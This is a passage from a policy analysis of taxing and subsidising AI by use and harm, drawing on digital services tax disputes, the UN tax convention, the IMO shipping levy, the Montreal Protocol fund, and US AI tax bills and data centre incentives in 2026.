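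The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its tax just before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. A year later he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The threat came a day after the EU ratified one of those deals, and the EU refused to back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

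Even a small chance of retaliation may deter a government. Suppose a country collects $500 million a year from its tax and sells $30 billion of goods to the United States. If a tariff halved those sales, exporters would lose $15 billion in revenue. A one-in-ten chance of the tariff would therefore mean an expected loss of $1.5 billion in sales, three times what the tax raises. Trump's threats do face legal limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had set country by country under emergency powers, and the law he used next allows tariffs for only 150 days.

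The EU is again considering a tax of its own. António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, proposed a charge on companies that earn more than €750 million worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Germany is open to exploring the idea but that Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant. Any one of them could block it, because a new EU tax needs unanimous support. The European Commission shelved a similar 2018 plan to make way for OECD talks, which have still not produced a replacement for the national taxes.

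An AI tax that charged every company the same rate for the same harm would be easier to defend against accusations of discrimination. But if it exempted companies below a certain size, those paying would be mainly American, and the US government would probably object just as strongly.

### The UN tax convention

Many poorer countries want the United Nations, rather than the OECD, to write international tax rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 119 to 9 to open negotiations on a tax convention. The United States voted against, and its delegation walked out of the talks two months later.

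By September 2026 the talks were about halfway through, with roughly a year left before the formal deadline. *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) reports that negotiators have drafts of three binding agreements: the convention, a protocol on taxing cross-border services and another on tax disputes. They began going through the text line by line in August. But they have not settled which countries may tax what, or how much authority the OECD would keep, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026).

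The services protocol matters most for AI because many existing treaties prevent a country from taxing the profits of a foreign company that serves its residents entirely from abroad. If the protocol changed that, a country with no AI industry would have a firmer legal basis for taxing the AI services its people buy. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments support a duty to renegotiate older tax treaties that conflict with the convention. Without such a duty, the old treaties could block the new taxing right for years. If the United States stays outside the convention, its treaties will not change.

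### The plan to charge ships for their emissions

The closest precedent for differential taxation is the shipping plan of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its members approved the plan in April 2025. It would charge ships that burn dirty fuel, reward ships that burn clean fuel and put the revenue into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their fleets.

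The plan sets two targets for a ship's emissions per unit of energy it uses. In 2028, the first year, the looser target would be 4% below a 2008 reference level and the stricter one 17% below it. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one.

Suppose a ship uses fuel at the reference level and emits 100,000 tonnes a year. The looser target allows it 96,000 tonnes and the stricter one 83,000. It would pay

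4,000 × $380 + 13,000 × $100 = $2.82 million.

A ship that did the same work with fuel 30% cleaner would emit 70,000 tonnes, 13,000 below the stricter target. It could sell that surplus for up to $4.9 million to ships above the looser target, which would otherwise pay $380 a tonne. The scheme therefore charges ships more as they do more harm and rewards the cleanest, as a schedule of AI taxes and subsidies would.

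The plan has not taken effect. In October 2025 the IMO voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year, after the United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port charges. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the plan emerged largely intact from another round of talks in September 2026. In early December the members again failed to adopt it. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among the plan's supporters, and the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers among its opponents.

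The talks will now continue from a weaker text, which would start with one target and split it into two at an unspecified date. It would also let shipping companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and keep the returns. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to profitable projects and that small islands would benefit last. AI companies could seek a similar concession by asking to count spending on their own safety research towards the tax, including research they would have done anyway.

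MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that talks will resume in April 2027 and that ships would not have to comply with a carbon price before 2030. The US delegation instead proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would cover liquefied natural gas as well as cleaner fuels. Arbel's AI proposal similarly moved from penalties to credits.

Shipping should be an easier case than AI. One agency already regulates the industry, fuel records show roughly how much a ship emits, and a single number describes the harm. The industry's main trade body even wants a global rule, which it hopes would replace countries' separate carbon prices so that ships are not charged twice for the same emissions (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). AI companies might come to support a common tax for the same reason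 if enough countries introduced their own. In shipping, though, industry support did not overcome the opposition of a few powerful oil-exporting governments.

### The fund that helped protect the ozone layer

Payments worked better under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. In 1990 the members created a fund through which rich countries pay the extra cost to poorer countries of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member is now a party. Donors have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991, about a fifth of what the invented AI schedule would raise in one year.

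Trade rules supported the fund, because members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The United States also had a strong reason to act on its own. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that if the United States alone cut these chemicals, Americans would gain benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. From 1990 the US government taxed the chemicals according to the harm they do, with higher rates for those that destroy more ozone. It also taxed imports that contained the chemicals or were made with them.

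Countries can also check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere, though this would not detect a dangerous AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to reduce. Under a separate climate scheme, some factories made more of a refrigerant because they could earn money by destroying one of its by-products. If a fund paid countries to close dangerous AI projects, some might start projects in order to be paid to close them. It would be safer to spend the money on giving countries cheap access to approved AI systems, or to computing for public health and science, for as long as they applied the agreed taxes.

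Paying a country to join an agreement can make the agreement worthwhile for everyone when countries differ. Suppose joining would cost one country $3 billion in lost business and save it $1 billion in harm, while saving the other members $6 billion. The country would lose $2 billion overall, so any payment between $2 billion and $6 billion would leave both sides better off. But payments alone cannot keep five identical countries in an agreement, because each would have the same claim to be paid and none would be left to pay the others.

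### Border charges, clubs and taxes on use

A border charge reduces leakage by applying a country's tax to imports. Since January 2026, EU importers of steel, cement, fertiliser and several other goods have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, minus any carbon price the producer already paid abroad. The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to introduce a carbon price themselves, because the money then goes to them instead of the EU.

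The same method could cover frontier research. Suppose the EU taxes research compute at 25%, and a foreign developer spends $4 billion a year on research compute and makes a tenth of its sales in the EU. If its home country has no such tax, the EU could charge the developer a tenth of the $1 billion it would have owed at the EU's rate, or $100 million. The EU would first need reliable records of the developer's research compute, and the developer's government might forbid the developer to share them. The charge would also not reach military projects or any other systems whose developers sell nothing in the EU.

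The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, agreements without a penalty collapsed, and regions did very little to cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get almost every region to join. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough, because joining cost many regions more than the tariff did. An AI club would face the same limit. A modest penalty could support a low tax on fraud tools, but hardly a tax high enough to add years to frontier development.

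The club also has to be large enough for its tariffs to hurt. The United States has used Nordhaus's method in reverse by threatening to penalise countries that adopt digital services taxes, and few countries can retaliate on the same scale. A club of AI taxers might have more leverage through chips than through trade in general, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all control important steps in making them. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it safely and keep advanced chips from those that do not. His plan has the United States lead the club. Without American support, the other chip-making countries would have to defy their main military ally.

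Taxing AI where people use it needs the least cooperation. Irwin and colleagues point out that advanced chips and the companies that build leading models are concentrated in a few rich countries, mostly the United States and China. A tax at the point of sale would let every other country collect revenue from its own users, and developers could not avoid it by moving their servers. Many governments already make foreign sellers of films, music and software register and pay value-added tax on sales to their residents, so the administrative methods exist.

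A tax on use corrects only part of the problem. The one Irwin and colleagues propose applies to final consumers and exempts AI that businesses buy as an input, so it would miss much commercial use. It also leaves training untaxed, so it would slow frontier research only by reducing developers' revenue. If countries that account for 40% of a developer's $100 billion in sales charged a 20% tax, they would collect at most $8 billion, or 8% of its worldwide revenue.

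### Verifying a tax and verifying a halt

Some advocates of a slowdown want a ban instead. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and move it to a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing.

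The limit of 16 chips is low because inspectors could not watch every small computer. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach the forbidden total. Somebody hiding that many chips could do little with them unless better methods sharply reduced the computing needed for a dangerous model.

| | Tax on AI uses | Halt |
|---|---|---|
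| What inspectors need to know | Sales, amounts of computing and what customers do with it | Where the chips are, whether they are training a large model, and what researchers are working on |
| Does the customer's purpose matter? | Yes, because it determines the rate | Mostly no |
| Result of missing 1% of activity | About 1% of the tax goes unpaid | Possibly the failure of the whole agreement |
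| Easiest way for a government to cheat | Quietly refund the tax | Hide a data centre or a research group |

A tax agreement can tolerate small errors, but it requires detailed information and trust in other countries' tax offices. A government could charge its developers $10 billion and return the money as cheap electricity for their data centres. The published tax rate would comply with the agreement, but the developers would have little reason to cut back. Speck similarly asks whether low-tax countries will respond to the minimum tax by competing through other incentives. An AI agreement would need rules on subsidies as well as taxes, and inspectors with access to public accounts.

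A tax meant to prevent a catastrophe leaves no room for error, because a single untaxed project could do the damage. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips, just as they would under a halt. Scher's treaty provides for pressure on countries outside it, ranging from measures such as trade restrictions to disabling hardware. No government would take such risks to collect an unpaid tax on AI office assistants. A tax agreement could still help prepare for a halt, because registers of chips and records of large training runs would be useful for both.

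### Whether the United States and China can block a scheme

Irwin and colleagues list one objection to their own proposal as the possibility that the AI superpowers could veto it. Neither country can formally veto another government's domestic tax, and the minimum tax has survived without full American participation. But it survived because other governments exempted American companies. In shipping, a coalition led by the United States has twice prevented adoption.

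China's record gives less reason to treat it as a permanent opponent. It joined the Montreal Protocol once the fund existed, and it supports the shipping plan. But both agreements concern pollution, and China may see frontier AI as a matter of military power, as the United States does. Either country could also refuse a tax by arguing that the other would cheat.

A scheme without the United States or China could still tax everyday harms and raise money for safety. It could do little to slow frontier research, because most of that research would continue untaxed in those two countries. The ozone treaty suggests they might join if each came to believe that the danger to its own people far exceeded what it would lose by restraint. Neither government has yet acted on such a belief. In July 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. That September, a White House adviser told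 the UN Security Council that the United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies.

Smaller groups have gone further, though with voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers include some of the companies that a frontier tax would burden most, but promising to share warnings costs them very little compared with a tax.

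Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent inspectors would also be useful to a tax agreement, because governments would need reports of computing use from someone other than the taxpayers. Guterres's deadline falls in late 2027, within months of the deadline for the UN tax convention and the next attempts to settle the shipping charge.

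## AI taxes and subsidies proposed or enacted so far

In 2026, Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centres use, and the US federal government began charging a tariff on certain AI chips. Members of Congress have proposed several more charges. None of these measures reserves money for AI safety or binds any other country, and only the tariff's rate depends on how the buyer uses the chips.

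| Measure | Stage | What sets the charge | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | Began July 2026 | Electricity used | State budget |
| US chip tariff | Began January 2026 | Place and type of use | Federal budget |
| Representative Casar's token tax | Bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue, and the unemployment rate | Jobs programmes |
| Senator Sanders's wealth fund | Bill | Half of three companies, once | The public, or as Congress decides |
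| Representative Salinas's electricity tax | Bill | Electricity used | Housing, public land, infrastructure |
| Senator Wyden's data centre tax | Outline | Data centres' receipts | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms |
| Senator Kelly's fund | Outline | Undecided | Workers, infrastructure, the environment |

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia taxes data centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they use, until the end of June 2028. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind. Utilities collect most of it through their bills, and operators that generate their own power report their use and pay directly. The tax is therefore easy to audit, which is why Faivre and Cen favoured electricity as a tax base.

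The tax rate is the same whatever the computers are used for. For a chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and costs $2 an hour to use, the tax adds 1.1 cents an hour, or about half of one per cent. The invented schedule charged frontier research 50 cents for the same hour.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) caps the state's revenue at $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that, an operator that expands would still pay a larger share, but the industry's total after refunds stays at $600 million, whereas a corrective tax would keep charging for every additional unit of harm.

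The revenue from Virginia's data center tax goes into the state's general fund, and Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that the budget uses part of it to help local jurisdictions.

### A chip tariff that varies by use

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* explains that chips for US data centres are exempt. So are chips for American research, startups, consumer electronics, factory robots and public agencies, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Chips bound for China first enter the United States for testing, so the tariff works mainly as a fee on those sales.

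This is the closest any government has come to differential taxation, since the same chip is taxed at 25% for one use and not at all for another. But the categories follow national advantage rather than social value. A chip for a Chinese hospital is taxed at the full rate, while one for an American startup that builds tools for committing fraud is exempt. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the tariff's purpose as protecting national security, partly by encouraging domestic production. White & Case points out that the instructions do not explain how importers should prove their claimed use, which leaves room for the kind of relabelling that Chen and colleagues found in China.

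Alongside the charge, the US government loosened its controls on selling these chips to China. A January rule replaced the default of refusing licences with case-by-case decisions. By May, officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

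In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. If the government collected the 25% tariff on the full sale price of all those chips, it received about $600 million.

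Such a charge can slow or speed up a risky activity, depending on what it replaces. A 25% fee would reduce sales of chips that anyone could already buy, but it increases sales when it replaces a near-ban.

### Proposals in Congress and abroad

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. The bill would require a large AI company to pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company with tokens worth $12 billion and AI revenue of $10 billion would owe $300 million, since 3% of its revenue is more than the $240 million due on its tokens. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises.

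Casar's bill is unusual because the tax would rise with a measure of harm, unemployment. However, unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and a company whose products help workers would pay the same rate as one whose products replace them. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the money would go to a trust fund for jobs in fields such as childcare, construction and scientific research. Safety researchers could conceivably benefit from the research funding, but the bill's purpose is employment.

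Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A one-time tax gives a company no reason to prefer one use of its models over another. Public ownership might, because the public would have votes. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the scholars whose idea Sanders adopted argue that ownership would give the public a voice inside the companies. A fund with half the shares could press for directors who would refuse to sell a dangerous product. But the fund would lose money whenever they refused, and citizens who expected payments from it might object.

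Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect "contributions" from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. In May 2026 Kelly told Bloomberg Government that a tax was one possibility, but he did not give an amount or describe the alternatives.

Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data centre operators at a low single-digit percentage of their receipts. The tax would also cover large developers that use their own chips and so have no receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would calculate minimum receipts for the largest companies as their costs plus a profit margin. If a developer's data centre cost $5 billion a year to run and the margin were 10%, its taxable receipts would be at least $5.5 billion, and a 3% tax would come to at least $165 million.

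That method would cover internal research, but it would treat research on vaccines and on cyberweapons alike. It would also do little to slow either. If a developer's compute were growing fourfold a year and a 3% tax reduced it by about 3%, the delay would be roughly eight days.

Wyden's staff asked the public how to spend the revenue, so safety research could still get a share. They left open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but the tax would apply to services from data centres in space.

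Representative Andrea Salinas's federal bill, which resembles Virginia's law, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres of more than one megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who belong to different parties, proposed a tax credit for 30% of what a company spends on training its workers in AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The credit would cover training in AI ethics as well as in writing prompts, but would not depend on what the workers then used AI for.

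Proposals outside the United States are vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe, but admitted he did not know how. A European tax would at least bind more than one country. South Korea's cut to its automation tax credit and the national digital services taxes already affect some AI companies, but neither depends on whether the AI is harmful or beneficial.

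### Thirty-four ways to tax AI

The bills in Congress are a small sample of what governments could do. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists options for local, state and federal governments. On a generous count, about a third of them would depend on a particular harm or use:

| Kind of tax | Options | Those that depend on a particular harm or use |
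|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Electricity, emissions and water charges |
| Chips | 2 | Tariff or export fee on AI chips |
| Data | 3 | Taxes on surveillance data and data brokers |
| AI companies and products | 10 | Taxes on surveillance advertising and robotaxis |
| Automation | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax, displaced-worker surcharge |
| General tax changes | 5 | None |

Most of the 34 options respond to lost jobs or to the burdens data centres place on their neighbours. The taxes on surveillance data and surveillance advertising come closest to singling out a harmful use, but none of the options specifically targets cyberattacks, pathogen design or the development of more dangerous models. Ramzanali's stated aims include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the burdens they impose locally, discouraging layoffs and limiting corporate power.

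Economists at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, tend to favour broader taxes. Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, but their remedy, taxing income from capital more effectively, would not separate those uses either. *Future tax policy*, a Brookings paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), does propose distinguishing between uses, by taxing AI services that people consume but not AI that businesses use for production. That could make economic sense, but it would exempt a company's AI whether the company developed medicines or spyware.

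ITEP, a US tax research group, groups the options in Congress under three broad purposes: sharing the gains more fairly, addressing AI's specific harms, and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. Differential taxation falls under the second, where proposals so far mostly concern electricity and jobs. An article in IPS Journal is a rare exception. It suggests that an AI tax could fund safety research and encourage safer models, but it doesn't give a rate or a test for which models would count as safer.

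### Existing support for AI

Governments already subsidise AI on a much larger scale than they tax it. Ramzanali cites a calculation that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that related to AI. By comparison, the federal centre for AI testing could receive at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026.

One of the largest tax breaks lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase, instead of over several years. At the 21% federal rate, a profitable company that spends $1 billion on chips can reduce that year's tax by $210 million. Companies can also deduct the costs of domestic research immediately and claim a credit for some of them. A laboratory gets the same treatment whether its research makes a model safer or more dangerous.

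Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) adds that the tax code subsidises corporate borrowing for data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill would withdraw the immediate deduction from AI data centres. The Tax Foundation estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years but warns that it could drive investment overseas.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, according to Ramzanali, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax credit for safety research like the one Eyal and Arbel propose would give them little immediate help unless the government paid it in cash or let them sell it. A tax on their profits would also raise nothing yet.

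States also offer their own incentives to compete for data centres. Virginia exempts data centre equipment from sales tax if the operator invests at least $150 million and creates at least 50 jobs that pay 1.5 times the local average. These conditions concern only local economic benefits, so a data centre can meet them equally well whether it trains a model to detect cancer or to write scams. State auditors found that the exemption saved data centres $928.6 million in fiscal year 2023 and that the state recovered about 48 cents of each dollar of lost revenue.

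The exemption is now worth nearly $2 billion a year, according to *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026). After paying $600 million in electricity tax, the industry still gains about $1.4 billion. If the auditors' ratio still holds, the exemption costs the state about $1 billion a year after counting the extra revenue, and the new tax recovers a little over half of that. Legislators are studying the exemption again, with recommendations due by 15 December 2026.

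Some economists dispute that tax breaks for data centres are always subsidies. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that exempting business purchases from sales tax makes the tax system more neutral when the exemption is generally available. This argument is weaker for Virginia's exemption, because only companies that make a high minimum investment qualify. A neutral tax system also would not favour beneficial uses of AI over harmful ones.

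Other governments mostly support AI to strengthen their own industries. According to Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The plan is part of a wider effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some local governments in China cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. This discount depends on who made the chip, whereas operators of the European centres could choose to reserve cheap computing time for hospitals and safety researchers.

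### What voters support

Two polls cited by Ramzanali suggest that taxing AI is popular in the United States. In an October 2026 survey of registered voters in presidential battleground states, 64% supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for the advocacy group Working Families Power, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers.

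The wording of the June question probably raised support, since it names an unpopular taxpayer, a visible harm and a popular use for the money. Both surveys also covered only particular groups of voters. Neither result shows whether people would pay more for their own AI services or accept a subsidy for a technology company that did something useful.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 US adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. This question was closer to the trade-off behind differential technological development, but it was about rules, and voters may feel differently about a tax that lets a company pay to continue.

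### Lobbying and political capture

Virginia's negotiations over taxing data centres show how a charge linked to harm can become a flat one. The state Senate first wanted to end the centres' sales tax exemption. House leaders would agree only to tie the exemption to environmental standards, and later withdrew that offer. The Senate then proposed a fee based on each data centre's emissions, which would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years. The final deal kept the exemption without environmental conditions and replaced the emissions fee with a flat electricity tax worth $1.2 billion.

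The industry had defended its incentives for years by threatening to build elsewhere, but lobbying may not fully explain the result. The governor and House Democrats argued that ending the exemption early would amount to breaking a contract. The industry's trade group also opposed the final deal and said Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner".

Aton reports that the threat to leave had become less convincing because other states were also considering restrictions. This supports the case for an international agreement.

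Another concern about the chip tariff is that it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the official in charge of export licences pressed staff to approve sales faster. His agency told the Associated Press that its licensing follows a published rule with significant extra security requirements. These reports do not show that tariff revenue influenced the decisions, and officials had approved only about a quarter of the chips the companies asked to sell.

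AI companies also help to shape the taxes they might pay. Kelly said he had had a "number of conversations" with them about how they might contribute to his fund. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly new taxes on automated labour. A higher corporate income tax would cost OpenAI nothing while it is making losses. Consulting taxpayers is normal and can prevent mistakes, but no trade group represents the people who might suffer from a cyberattack or a pandemic in these discussions.

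Some AI leaders support taxation more openly. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy". He warned billionaires that they would otherwise get a worse version "designed by a mob" (quoted in Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). He was arguing for redistribution, which would not require Anthropic to pay more for its riskier models.

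### Passing a tax through the budget

Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax laws more easily than most regulation. A bill usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but a procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority. Virginia's tax also passed as part of a budget, after months of deadlock that threatened to cause the state's first government shutdown. Because the state needed a budget, legislators had to reach a decision on the tax, which they might never have done with a separate AI bill.

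Congress has already used reconciliation to tax a harmful activity and subsidise its alternatives. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed the Senate 51 to 50, combined a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities with large tax credits for clean energy. Three years later, a new majority used the same procedure to postpone the methane charge until 2034 and end many of the credits early. A later Congress could undo an AI tax passed this way just as quickly, which would weaken the tax's effect on research.

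Reconciliation also limits what a law can contain. Senators can remove a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax on computing or a fund for safety research could probably stay, but a requirement to test models before release probably could not. It is less clear whether a tax rate that depended on a safety test could stay, and opponents would challenge it. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a reconciliation bill to stop states from regulating AI, by denying federal money to those that did. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

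In June 2026, Roll Call found little momentum for AI bills in Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued that an AI tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere, but Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, called the idea of taxing AI companies "not bad". The bills from Casar, Sanders, Salinas and Warner will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

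A simple majority would be enough only for the domestic part of differential taxation. A treaty committing the United States to the rates would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting.
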